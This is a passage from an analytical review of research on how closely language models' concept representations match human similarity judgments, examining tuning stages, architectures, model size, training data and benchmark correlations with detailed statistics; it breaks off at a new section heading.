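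Tulu 3 is Ai2's series of tuned models built on Llama. Ai2's model card, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B*, lists the model of that name as the final version, after RLVR. Its base is Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which isn't in the ranking. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is Meta's separately tuned version, not a stage of Tulu 3. The row therefore starts and ends with the final models of two different tuning processes.

| Model | Base | Supervised | DPO | RLVR |
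|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instella-3B | 0.241 | 0.293 | 0.374 | – |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.179 | 0.347 | 0.357 | 0.241 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 0.299 | 0.392 | 0.406 | 0.414 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, as published | 0.358 | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.424 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, corrected | – | 0.301 | 0.352 | 0.358 |
| Average, as published | 0.269 | 0.333 | 0.372 | 0.360 |
| Average without Llama | 0.240 | 0.344 | 0.379 | 0.328 |

In the published results, Llama is the only model that gets worse with supervised tuning, and it gains the most from RLVR. Correcting the labels removes both anomalies. Without the Llama row, the average gain from supervised tuning rises from 0.064 to 0.104, so the published average understates the effect of this stage. DPO adds another 0.035 on average, most of it from Instella. If the regression also counted the finished Tulu 3 model as a base model, its estimate for tuning is slightly too low.

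RLVR added only 0.006 for Tulu 3 and 0.008 for OLMo-2-13B, but OLMo-2-7B lost 0.116. Studdiford and colleagues describe the effect of this stage as more muted and don't explain the drop. After training on mathematics problems, OLMo-2-7B might have tended to explain its choice instead of replying with an item name, which would have produced more unusable answers. The number of unusable answers at each stage would show whether this happened.

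Instella also improved before any of these stages. Its developers trained the base model in two steps, and its alignment rose from 0.106 after the first to 0.241 after the second, as much as it gained from all its later tuning. Developers often add question-and-answer text towards the end of base training, so some base models may already have been trained to answer questions. This could be why a few of them, such as Falcon3-10B-Base, have such high alignment.

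### Models that also learn from images

In a simple comparison, Studdiford and colleagues found no difference in alignment between models trained on images and text-only models (t = 0.34), even though the human map comes from judgments of photographs. With the other features held fixed, image training lowered alignment by 0.102. They conclude that current ways of combining images and text may limit how human-like a model's concepts are.

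This is weak evidence. Only seven models in the ranking can take images as input: the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, and Phi-3.5-vision. Studdiford and colleagues list this small number as a limitation, and the 95% interval for the effect runs from −0.20 to almost exactly zero.

The tuned Gemma 3 models score between 0.431 and 0.460, about the same as the two larger tuned Gemma 2 models, which are text-only (0.433 and 0.440), so image training doesn't seem to have lowered their scores. The base Gemma 3 models score much lower, at 0.127 to 0.147, and could account for most of the negative effect if the regression counted them as image models. Because the tuned versions score so much higher, the base models' low scores probably have more to do with difficulty answering the question than with image training. Phi-3.5-vision scores lower than the text-only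 Phi-3.5-mini, a model of similar size (0.400 against 0.457), but this is only one pair of models.

### Less common architectures

Almost all the models in the study are decoders, which read text from left to right and predict the next token. The exceptions are six encoder-decoder models and three state-space models.

An encoder-decoder has one part that reads the whole input and another that writes the output. Two of the six encoder-decoders are versions of Google's T5, which learned mainly by filling in gaps in text, and they score 0.103 and 0.095. The other four are versions of Flan-T5, which Google trained further on a large collection of instructions, and they range from 0.111 for the smallest to 0.302 for the largest. The largest has 11 billion parameters and does about as well as Llama-2-13B-chat (0.299), a decoder from the following year. Newer tuned decoders of similar size do better,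 such as Gemma-3-12B (0.431), but they were also trained with more recent methods. The scores therefore don't show that either design has more human-like concepts.

State-space models keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. The two small Mamba models score 0.083 and 0.077, and Falcon3-Mamba-7B scores 0.224. All three are base models, so they are best compared with other base models. Falcon3-Mamba-7B is well within the range of base decoders with seven billion parameters (0.104 to 0.294). The small Mamba models score a little below base decoders of similar size, such as OLMo-2-1B (0.123). Without a tuned state-space model, we can't tell whether the architecture itself lowers scores.

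Phi-3.5-MoE is the only clear mixture-of-experts model, a type that uses only some of its parameters for each token. It ranks third with 0.468, level with its ordinary relative Phi-3-medium. The doubtful entry "gpt-oss-20b" would be a second if it were OpenAI's model, but the study lists its hidden states as 6,144 numbers long. That length fits GPT-NeoX-20B, while OpenAI's model has hidden states of 2,880 numbers, so the entry's score can't count for or against either design.

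Alignment didn't measurably depend on vocabulary size (r = 0.10) or on the activation function (p = 0.26), the formula each unit applies to its input.

### Small encoders against large decoders

The 77-model study leaves out pure encoders such as BERT, which read a text in both directions but don't write answers. In *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), Shani, LeCun and colleagues included encoders by taking embeddings from inside more than 40 models. They found that some small encoders matched human categories better than much larger decoders.

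The human data come from classic psychology experiments by Eleanor Rosch in 1973 and 1975 and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg in 1978. In these experiments, people rated how typical items are of their category. For instance, most people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Together, the experiments cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds.

To test the categories, Shani and colleagues had a computer sort each model's embeddings into as many groups as there were human categories. The sorting method, k-means, assigns each word to the nearest group centre, recalculates the centres and repeats. They then compared the groups with the human categories using adjusted mutual information (AMI):

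$$\text{AMI} = \frac{I - E[I]}{\bar{H} - E[I]}$$

*I* is the information that the two groupings share, *E*[*I*] is what random groupings would share, and *H̄* is the average information in the two groupings. The score is 1 if the groupings are identical and about 0 if they agree only by chance.

The first test used static embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers a model looks up for each token before any processing. Averaged over the three data sets, BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, had an AMI of 0.21, while Qwen1.5-72B, more than 200 times as large, had 0.03. But the other two encoders, RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large, scored 0.14 and 0.13, no better than the best decoder, Gemma-2-9B, with 0.14. The encoders' advantage in this test depends heavily on BERT.

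Part of BERT's lead may come from how it splits words. A model that stores "badger" as two pieces has no single embedding for it at this stage, and an average of the pieces may mean little. BERT and Gemma split the items least, into 1.65 tokens on average, compared with 2.19 for Llama and Qwen. Shani and colleagues argue that splitting can't explain the differences because most models share much of their vocabulary, but BERT is the exception, with less than 16% in common with any other group. Still, RoBERTa splits words even more than Llama does and scores higher, so splitting isn't the whole explanation.

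Static embeddings also put decoders at a disadvantage because they leave out the later layers, where a decoder does most of its processing. When Shani and colleagues placed each word in the sentence "This is a …" and used each model's best layer, AMI rose to around 0.55 for language models in general. Encoders then did about as well as much larger decoders, or better. This fairer comparison supports the more modest conclusion that a model doesn't need to be large or able to write text to sort words into human categories.

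Shani and colleagues checked whether training data explained the encoder advantage by comparing four model families whose data they could roughly match: GPT, Pythia, Cerebras and T5. The advantage remained, but T5 is the only one of the four with an encoder, and it also has a decoder.

Typicality was harder for every type of model. For each item, such as "robin", Shani and colleagues measured how similar its embedding was to that of its category name, "bird", and correlated these similarities with people's typicality ratings.

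| Model | Rosch 1973 | Rosch 1975 | McCloskey and Glucksberg 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP text encoder (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| word2vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |

These are again static embeddings. At the layer that sorts words into categories best, BERT's correlations fall to between −0.12 and 0.15, so its advantage over the decoders largely disappears. RoBERTa is also an encoder, but it has almost no correlation at either layer. Word2vec has the most consistent results, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.44 on all three data sets. CLIP is an OpenAI model that learned to match photographs with captions, and its text encoder has only 63 million parameters. Its high scores seem to conflict with the idea that image training makes concepts less human-like, although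 they also drop sharply at the later layer.

Shani and colleagues claim more broadly that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, but lose nuance as a result. They base this on a score, *L*, that adds the information the groups keep about individual items to the average squared distance between items and their group's centre. A lower score means a more efficient grouping, and the models' groups score lower than the human categories. This is partly a result of the method, because k-means chooses groups to keep those distances small, and people did not have that aim when they formed categories such as furniture.

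Across 13 instruction-tuned models, *L* had no statistically significant correlation with MMLU scores (−0.20, p = 0.51). With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.39. *L* measures compactness rather than resemblance to people, so this result doesn't directly show whether models with higher benchmark scores have more human-like concepts.

The typicality results address that question more directly. Twelve of the 13 models also have static typicality correlations, measured on their base versions. A model's average typicality correlation over the three data sets correlates with its MMLU score at only about 0.15. Without Gemma-2-9B, which is highest on both, the figure is about −0.24. So in this small group, MMLU scores don't usefully predict whether a model's static embeddings place robins closer to "bird" than they place penguins.

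## Do larger models match human concepts better?

Larger models match human concepts better on average, but most of the improvement occurs among small models. In the 77-model study, alignment has a correlation of 0.45 with the number of parameters, 0.41 with the number of layers and 0.33 with the amount of training text. In the Gemma 3 family, almost all the gain occurs between 270 million and four billion parameters.

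There are theoretical reasons to expect size to help. According to *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), neural networks tend toward simple, efficient solutions, and more so as they grow, so larger models end up with similar representations that mirror the structure of their data. If human concepts have much the same structure, larger models should come closer to them. *Large language models partially converge toward human-like concept organization* (2023) reported that, in four model families, bigger and better models organise concepts more like WikiData, a large database of facts. But a database can record that an owl is a bird without recording how similar people think owls and lions are. For images, however, Studdiford and colleagues cite a 2022 comparison of vision models in which size had little effect on how well they matched human judgments.

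### Why size drops out of the regression

Taken separately, the number of parameters accounts for about 20% of the variation in alignment, the number of layers for 17% and the amount of training text for 11%. But none of the three has a reliable effect in the regression that includes all the design features. The results can differ because a simple correlation compares larger models with smaller ones without accounting for their other differences. The regression is meant to compare models that differ in size but are alike in width, depth and everything else.

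Few such models exist, because a model's size follows almost entirely from its other dimensions. For a decoder built like Llama 2, the number of parameters is

$$N \approx L\,(4d^2 + 3dm) + 2Vd$$

where *L* is the number of layers, *d* the length of each hidden state, *m* the width of the MLP and *V* the size of the vocabulary. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers, an MLP width of 11,008 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The formula gives 6.74 billion parameters, which is the model's actual size. Anyone who holds those four dimensions fixed has also fixed the size.

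The regression adds features, while this formula multiplies them, so the regression can still estimate a separate coefficient for size. That coefficient is hard to interpret, though, because some of the benefit of size probably shows up in the positive coefficients for hidden-state length and MLP width.

Overlap between features also makes their coefficients less certain. Statisticians measure this with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − *R*²), where *R*² is the share of variation in one feature that the others predict. If the other features predicted 80% of the variation in size, the factor would be 5, and the standard error of the size coefficient would be √5, or about 2.2, times as large as without overlap. Studdiford and colleagues found low to intermediate overlap for all features, but errors in their list of model specifications may hide some of it. For example, they list the width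 (the length of the hidden states) of the smallest Gemma 3 model as 2,048 instead of 640, which makes width look less closely correlated with size than it is.

Mixture-of-experts models are an exception to the formula because they can have many more parameters without being much wider or deeper. Phi-3.5-MoE has 42 billion parameters, 11 times as many as Phi-3.5-mini, but its alignment is only 0.011 higher (0.468 against 0.457). This shows that stored parameters add little, but it doesn't rule out a gain from a larger ordinary model, because Phi-3.5-MoE uses only about 6.6 billion of its parameters for each token.

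Once the regression accounts for a model's width, depth and tuning, the parameter count adds no detectable information about alignment. Making a model larger could still affect alignment, since developers usually do so by making it wider and deeper.

### One family at several sizes

Comparing models within a family avoids many of these problems, because the models usually share a design and much of their training method. The table shows alignment for tuned models in eight families. For OLMo 2, it also shows the versions that had only supervised tuning, because the 7B model lost much of its alignment in the last stage of tuning.

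| Tuned models | Under 1B | 1–3B | 3.8–9B | 11–14B | 27–32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0.085 | – | 0.438 | 0.431 | 0.460 |
| Gemma 2 | – | 0.321 | 0.440 | – | 0.433 |
| Qwen2.5 | – | – | 0.459 | 0.492 | – |
| OLMo 2, supervised tuning only | – | 0.168 | 0.347 | 0.392 | – |
| OLMo 2, finished | – | – | 0.241 | 0.414 | 0.423 |
| Phi-3, long-context versions | – | – | 0.412 | 0.450 | – |
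| Qwen3 | – | – | 0.388 | 0.337 | – |
| Llama 2 chat | – | – | 0.160 | 0.299 | – |
| Flan-T5 | 0.111 and 0.199 | 0.265 | – | 0.302 | – |

Gemma 3 covers the widest range of sizes. From 270 million to four billion parameters, alignment rises by 0.353, or about 0.09 per doubling in size. From four to 27 billion, it rises by only 0.022, or less than 0.01 per doubling, so about 94% of the total gain comes by four billion. The study didn't test a Gemma 3 model between the two smallest sizes, so we can't tell whether alignment rises steadily or jumps between them. The small dip at 12 billion is probably noise, though the ranking includes no margin of error for individual models.

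Part of the early gain may come from learning to answer the question. The 270-million-parameter model scores no better after tuning (0.085) than before (0.092), while the four-billion-parameter model's score triples. Linhardt and colleagues found that very small tuned models can have human-like hidden states and still answer similarity questions at chance. The same may be true of the smallest Gemma 3.

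Gemma 2 levels off similarly, with no gain from 9B to 27B parameters. OLMo 2 levels off later. With supervised tuning only, its alignment doubles from 1B to 7B and rises a little more at 13B. The finished 32B model is only slightly ahead of the finished 13B one. Qwen2.5 improves from 7B to 14B, but we can't tell from two sizes whether it has leveled off. Qwen3 gets worse over the same range. Flan-T5 improves with every increase in size, but its largest model is still well below the level where the Gemma models level off.

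Base models show a less consistent pattern. Base Gemma 3 models score between 0.127 and 0.147 from four to 27 billion parameters, with no upward trend, and T5 and the small Mamba models score slightly lower at the larger of their two sizes. Larger base models do better in several other families. OLMo 2 rises from 0.123 at one billion to 0.299 at 13 billion, and Qwen2.5 rises from 0.104 at seven billion to 0.363 at 14 billion. Base Gemma 2 rises from 0.178 at nine billion to 0.369 at 27 billion, while the tuned versions show no gain. The larger base model may be better at recognising that the prompt calls for an item name, which both models learn from tuning.

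Above three billion parameters, model family and tuning method matter more than size. Across the 28 finished instruction-tuned decoders in that range, the correlation between alignment and the logarithm of size is only about 0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct are about the same size, but their scores differ by 0.299. The seven-billion-parameter version of Orca 2, Microsoft's retuned Llama 2, scores 0.315, about twice as high as Llama-2-7B-chat and slightly higher than the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

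Benchmark scores keep rising at model sizes where Gemma's alignment has levelled off. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) lists MMLU scores for the base Qwen2.5 models of 65.6 at three billion parameters, 74.2 at seven billion, 79.7 at 14 billion and 83.3 at 32 billion. If alignment generally flattens at around four to nine billion parameters, a higher MMLU score among larger models in the same family would be weak evidence of more human-like concepts.

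### More training text

The correlation of 0.33 with the amount of training text is harder to check. Studdiford and colleagues list the number of training tokens for only about a dozen models. They report p < 0.01, which a correlation of 0.33 needs about 60 models to reach, so they must have used token counts for many more models than they list.

Some of the listed token counts also leave out earlier training. Falcon3-10B-Base, the best-aligned base model, is listed with two trillion tokens, but its developers made it by enlarging a seven-billion-parameter model that they had already trained on 14 trillion.

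Training on more text doesn't make up for a very small model. Google trained the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 on six trillion tokens and the four-billion-parameter version on four trillion, but the larger model matches human concepts far better after tuning. The 27-billion-parameter version, trained on 14 trillion tokens, does little better than the four-billion-parameter one.

Shani and colleagues tested how the amount of training text affects a single model, using 57 saved versions of OLMo-7B trained on about four billion to 2.5 trillion tokens. The model's AMI with human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 training steps, or roughly 0.4 trillion tokens, and then improved slowly over the remaining 457,000 steps. Broad categories therefore seem to form early in training, but this test would not detect any finer similarities that form later.

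### Five commercial models

A study of newer and probably much larger models also reports that size helps, but its evidence is weaker than it looks from the statistics. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (Hong, Shao and Feng, 2026) compared GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 with 20 native Mandarin speakers. People and models rated 766 verbs and nouns from spoken stories on ten properties, such as how strongly each word relates to movement, space, emotion or being alive. Each model rated every word five times, and the researchers averaged the ratings.

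They then measured how similar each pair of properties was in its ratings across all the words. If words that score high on perception also tend to score high on movement, those two properties count as similar. Ten properties give 45 pairs, and the researchers used RSA to compare the models' pattern of similarities with people's. This tests how properties relate to one another, while the 77-model study compared how concepts such as lions and owls relate, so a model could match people on one and not the other.

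Hong and colleagues report that larger models were more similar to people, a highly significant result (R² = 0.158, F(1,98) = 19.6). In a straight-line regression, the 98 is the number of data points minus two, so there were 100 points. A separate comparison of the five models has F(4,95), which also implies 100. The paper doesn't explain where the points come from, but comparing five models with each of 20 raters would give exactly 100.

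The reported R² seems to be the adjusted version, which corrects for the fact that any line fits a sample slightly too well. The unadjusted value follows from the F statistic:

$$R^2 = \frac{F}{F + 98} = \frac{19.6}{117.6} \approx 0.167$$

Adjusting this for 100 data points gives 0.158. Either way, the significance test treats the 100 points as independent, although they come from only five models. Using 20 raters makes each model's score more reliable, but it can't show whether the models differ because of size or something else.

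No one outside OpenAI knows the sizes of its four models. Hong and colleagues ranked them and DeepSeek-V3 from 1 to 5, in the order GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1. They say they based the ranking on third-party estimates, but one of the works they cite is OpenAI's own GPT-4 report, which gives no size. GPT-4o's position is particularly doubtful because OpenAI introduced it as faster and cheaper than the model before it, which would be surprising if it were larger. The researchers describe the ranking as a stand-in for capability, not a measure of parameter count.

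Even if the ranking by size is right, at least one larger model must have scored lower on similarity to people than a smaller one. The F statistic for the comparison of models implies that differences between the five account for about 44% of the variation. The trend with size accounts for only 17%, which is about 38% of the differences between models. If each model had scored at least as well as the one ranked below it, that share would be at least 50%.

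The clearest difference is between GPT-3.5 and the other four models, each of which was significantly more similar to people. Inconsistent answers don't seem to be the cause, because GPT-3.5's repeated ratings correlated at 0.80, compared with 0.75 for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-3.5 is the oldest of the five, so better training could explain the gap as well as size could.

For eight of the ten properties, models ranked as larger gave ratings closer to people's. The exceptions were emotion (p = 0.083) and animacy (p = 0.211), which is whether something is alive. Animacy is one of the main distinctions among the THINGS objects, separating lions and owls from taxis and tanks.

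### When larger models do worse

In *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026) found that larger models usually match human ratings of sentence similarity slightly less well. They tested nine base models from three families, with one to eight billion parameters. They averaged each model's final-layer hidden states over each sentence, compared these averages by cosine similarity, and correlated the results with human ratings from nine data sets.

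They also repeated the test after contrastive training, which teaches a model to place a sentence near one that follows from it and far from one that contradicts it. The table gives the rank correlations, multiplied by 100, for the smallest, middle and largest model in each family.

| Family | Before contrastive training | After contrastive training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (1B, 3B, 8B) | 53.3, 53.1, 52.5 | 80.5, 81.5, 82.4 |
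| Qwen3 (1.7B, 4B, 8B) | 42.5, 45.4, 41.6 | 79.6, 81.1, 82.2 |
| Falcon3 (1B, 3B, 7B) | 53.3, 53.9, 48.6 | 75.9, 77.6, 80.5 |

Before this training, the largest model in each family has the lowest score, although the mid-sized model has the highest in two of the three families. Afterwards, scores rise with size in every family. Zhang and colleagues suggest that larger models may hold more information about meaning in their middle layers, which a test of the final layer would miss. The reversal fits this explanation, but larger models might instead simply learn more from the 50,000 training examples. Testing the middle layers before any extra training would help distinguish the two explanations.

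In these same model families, scores on multiple-choice questions about science and general facts improved with size, even though the largest models did worse on a measure of human similarity. This pattern seems to depend heavily on how the researchers read the embeddings, so it is weak evidence that larger models have less human-like concepts.

Zhang and colleagues say their result is consistent with earlier work by Shani and colleagues, which they cite as finding that scale does not correlate with human semantic judgments. Two of the three authors, Jurafsky and Shani, worked on both papers. The earlier study tested categories and typicality, not sentences. Across models with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, it found no systematic relationship between a model's size and how well its best layer matched human categories in English. Computation per token didn't predict the match either.

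The typicality results in that study also vary by model family. Averaged over the three data sets, the correlation between static embeddings and people's typicality ratings rises from 0.06 to 0.15 between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3. For Qwen1.5, it falls from 0.12 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.05 at 32 billion. For Gemma 2, it is 0.17 at 2 billion, 0.20 at 9 billion and 0.13 at 27 billion.

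But when Shani and colleagues translated the words into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models matched human categories better in all four languages. The researchers think this is because the models were trained on less text in these languages, and larger models are more likely to have been trained on enough of it. Or larger models may learn more from the same limited text. Either way, size would help most with concepts that are hard to learn from the available data. A model with four billion parameters may already have been trained on enough English text about lions, taxis and bread to group them roughly as people do, which would also explain why Gemma 3 levels off so early.

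### Above 42 billion parameters

The largest model in the 77-model study is Phi-3.5-MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 42 billion parameters, and the largest dense model is OLMo-2-32B. We therefore can't infer from the plateau in the Gemma family how well the much larger open-weight models of 2026 match human concepts.

DeepSeek-V3 is in that range. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists a version with 685 billion parameters, 16 times as many as Phi-3.5-MoE. DeepSeek-V3 matched people better than GPT-3.5 did in the study by Hong and colleagues, but that study compared properties of words, so its result can't extend the curve for everyday objects. On the triplet test, several small open models aligned better with people than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5.4's size, but if it is much larger than those models, as seems likely, this suggests that size alone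 doesn't keep improving alignment.

Llama 3.1 would be a good family for a direct test, because Meta released tuned versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The smallest scored 0.424. Giving the other two the same 35,000 questions would extend the comparison to almost ten times the current maximum model size. If they also scored around 0.45, the plateau would look real, or the test would have reached its ceiling. A score of 0.6 would show that the Gemma models had levelled off for some other reason.

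## Could something else explain the correlation?

Other factors explain part of the correlation and could explain all of it. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so the correlation between BBH scores and alignment may largely reflect general ability. Instruction tuning alone can't explain that correlation, but it could together with a model's size, design and family. Many of the models are also related, which makes every correlation less certain than it would be with the same number of unrelated models.

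### Overlapping benchmarks

In the 77-model study, BBH and MMLU scores correlate at 0.94, so the two benchmarks rank the models almost identically. With MMLU scores held fixed, the partial correlation between BBH and alignment is

$$\frac{0.74 - 0.71 \times 0.94}{\sqrt{(1-0.71^2)(1-0.94^2)}} \approx 0.30$$

With the roles reversed, the result for MMLU is only 0.06.

This doesn't establish that BBH measures something that MMLU doesn't. The numerator is only 0.07, so small errors matter. Studdiford and colleagues rounded their correlations to two decimals, so the results without rounding could be anywhere from 0.26 to 0.34 for BBH and from 0.00 to 0.12 for MMLU. Chance adds more uncertainty than rounding does. If 40 models had scores, the 95% interval for BBH's 0.30 runs from about zero to 0.56.

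The table gives the same calculation for every benchmark, once with BBH scores held fixed and once with IFEval scores held fixed.

| Benchmark | Correlation with BBH | Correlation with IFEval | Link with alignment, BBH fixed | Link with alignment, IFEval fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | – | 0.44 | – | 0.67 |
| MMLU | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.58 |
| IFEval | 0.44 | – | 0.59 | – |
| MATH | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.28 |
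| GPQA | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.29 | 0.40 |
| MuSR | 0.50 | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.46 |

With 40 models, a partial correlation must be above about 0.32 or below about -0.32 to be significant at the usual 5% level. After controlling for BBH, only IFEval's correlation is significant.

### One ability behind all the scores?

Researchers find this overlap in most collections of benchmarks. In *benchmark correlations*, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median is 0.68 for pairs from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, which is nearly as high as the 0.79 for pairs from the same field.

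Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most between models, called the first component, and measures how much of the total variation it captures. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), the first component accounts for 90% of the variation in five benchmarks across 19 models. In *One Capability or Many?* (2026), it accounts for 79%. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used a related method on ten benchmarks and 156 models, and a single factor explained 75% of the variation.

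The published correlations from the 77-model study are enough to calculate the first component of its six benchmark scores. This component reflects a model's overall standing on the benchmarks and accounts for about 68% of the variation in scores. It correlates with alignment at 0.74, the same as BBH alone.

If alignment depended only on this general ability, each benchmark's correlation with alignment would be its correlation with the component multiplied by 0.74. This predicts correlations of 0.69 for BBH, 0.71 for MMLU, 0.67 for MATH and 0.35 for MuSR, all within about 0.06 of the actual figures. The predictions are less accurate for the other two benchmarks, at 0.70 for GPQA (actual 0.56) and 0.46 for IFEval (actual 0.68). General ability could explain most of the pattern, but instruction following seems to matter more than general ability alone would predict, and specialist science less.

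Some analyses find several abilities rather than one. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) extracted eight skills and found that adding parameters had little effect on seven of them. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found three factors. The largest, comprehension, correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such disagreements mainly to changes in the models tested and to sets of benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

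*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant analysis because it uses more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, the probable source of the scores in the 77-model study. It compares six possible structures for the benchmark scores, and the best overall was a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark. So a BBH score combines general ability with something specific to BBH, and we can't tell from the correlation of 0.74 which of the two is related to human-like concepts.

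### Following the prompt

BBH and IFEval overlap much less than BBH and MMLU, so they predict alignment better together than either does alone. With *r<sub>B</sub>* and *r<sub>I</sub>* for their correlations with alignment and *r<sub>BI</sub>* for their correlation with each other, the share of variation they jointly account for is

$$R^2 = \frac{r_B^2 + r_I^2 - 2\,r_B\,r_I\,r_{BI}}{1 - r_{BI}^2} = \frac{0.74^2 + 0.68^2 - 2(0.74)(0.68)(0.44)}{1 - 0.44^2} \approx 0.70$$

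BBH alone accounts for 55%, so IFEval adds about 15 percentage points.

The formula assumes that all three correlations come from the same models, which Studdiford and colleagues don't confirm. We can partly check this, because correlations calculated from one complete table of scores limit one another. For example, if A correlates with B at 0.9, and B with C at 0.9, then A and C must correlate at 0.62 or more. The correlations among the six benchmarks and Procrustes R² stay within such limits, as they would if they came from a single set of models. Correlations from different sets can break the limits but don't always, so these could still come from different sets.

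Studdiford and colleagues interpret IFEval's contribution as evidence that human-like similarity judgments depend on using knowledge as well as having it. On this view, a model that can't use what it knows about lions and owls to answer a question really is less human-like.

Alternatively, the triplet test may partly measure how well a model follows the prompt. IFEval scores would then predict alignment because models that don't reply as asked do worse on both tests.

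Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, make a similar objection to testing the reasoning of base models. Because a base model only predicts text, its output may not be an attempt at the right answer. For example, a textbook might print a question, then a wrong answer, then an explanation of the mistake. A base model that has learned this pattern could give a wrong answer to a question it can answer correctly. Chan and colleagues found such deliberate mistakes in the training text of OLMo 2, several versions of which are in the 77-model study. Studdiford and colleagues added the word "Answer:" to the prompt for base models, which makes an answer more likely but doesn't guarantee that it is an attempt at the right one.

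The correlations among the benchmarks also favour the obedience interpretation, if the scores come from the leaderboard. Hugging Face marks MATH by checking whether the model's written answer exactly matches the right one, and IFEval also requires written text. For the other four benchmarks, it compares the probabilities the model assigns to the options, so the model doesn't have to write anything. IFEval correlates at 0.67 with MATH but at no more than 0.50 with any of the other four. Holding IFEval constant also reduces MATH's correlation with alignment from 0.61 to 0.28. MATH, IFEval and the triplet test may therefore all depend on the ability to write an answer in the required form.

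A model can get a good BBH score on the leaderboard without producing a usable reply, so a shared requirement for usable replies can't explain the correlation between BBH and alignment.

Giving every model the same practice before the test would help separate the two interpretations. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) applied this idea to benchmarks. Two tests of mathematical problem-solving ranked models quite differently before practice, but the rankings were much more similar afterwards. For triplets, models could practise on numbers, with questions such as "Which is closest to 7: 8 or 20?" This would teach the format but nothing about concepts such as owls or taxis. If IFEval's link with alignment then largely disappeared, the link would have come from how well models follow the prompt.

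### Instruction tuning as a common cause

Instruction tuning raises alignment in most of the models that Studdiford and colleagues tested both before and after tuning. If it also raises benchmark scores, alignment and benchmark scores will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

Suppose four base models have benchmark scores of 10, 20, 10 and 20, and alignment scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The correlation among them is zero, because models with a score of 20 are no better aligned than models with a score of 10. Tuning then adds 30 points to every benchmark score and 0.3 to every alignment score. The correlation among the four tuned models is still zero, so the benchmark would not help someone choose the best aligned of them. But the correlation across all eight models is 0.90, because tuning raised both scores.

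Studdiford and colleagues don't report separate correlations for base and tuned models, and no one else seems to have calculated them. But the published figures show how far the correlation could fall. The 43 tuned models in the ranking have an average alignment of 0.346, and the 32 base models average 0.180. Tuning correlates with alignment at 0.61, so it accounts for about 37% of the variation in alignment.

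BBH accounts for 55%. Tuning and BBH together must account for at least as much, since adding a predictor never reduces the total. BBH therefore explains at least 18 of the 63 percentage points that tuning leaves unexplained, or 28%. This is equivalent to a correlation of 0.53. In general, if *r* is a benchmark's correlation with alignment and *s*² is the share of variation explained by the rival factor, then

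$$r_{\text{partial}}^2 \ge \frac{r^2 - s^2}{1 - s^2}$$

Even in the worst case, tuning would reduce BBH's correlation from 0.74 to 0.53, and it may not reduce the correlation at all. If tuning and BBH scores correlate at only 0.3, for instance, the correlation within the groups is still 0.74. In the worst case, the correlation would fall to 0.46 for MMLU and 0.38 for IFEval. For MATH, GPQA and MuSR, tuning could explain almost all of the correlation.

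These limits assume that tuning matters as much among the models with benchmark scores as in the full ranking. They also apply to base and tuned models pooled, after adjusting for the difference in average scores between the groups. The correlation among tuned models alone could be below 0.53 if the correlation among base models were higher. Studdiford and colleagues could easily calculate the correlation for tuned models from data they already have. Those models' alignment scores range from 0.085 to 0.492, which is enough variation for a real link to show up.

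Hardy and colleagues found that post-training, which includes instruction tuning, can have opposite effects on different benchmarks. The invented example, in which every model gains 30 points, is therefore too simple to describe real models.

The same reasoning applies to model size, which accounts for about 20% of the variation in alignment. Among models of equal size, BBH's correlation would still be at least 0.66. But several factors together could explain the entire correlation. In Studdiford and colleagues' regression, the design features and family baselines jointly account for 78% of the variation in alignment, more than BBH's 55%. Adding BBH scores to that regression would show whether these factors explain the correlation, though the answer would be imprecise with about 40 models and a dozen features.

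A model's age may explain several of these features. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, which produces high correlations between tests that have little else in common. The 77-model study covers models from 2019 to 2025, and its two T5 models, from 2019, are near the bottom of the alignment ranking. Developers improved the training text, design and tuning of models over those years, which could have raised both benchmark scores and alignment without a direct connection between them. Correlating the two among models released in the same year would be a simple check.

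### Related models are not independent cases

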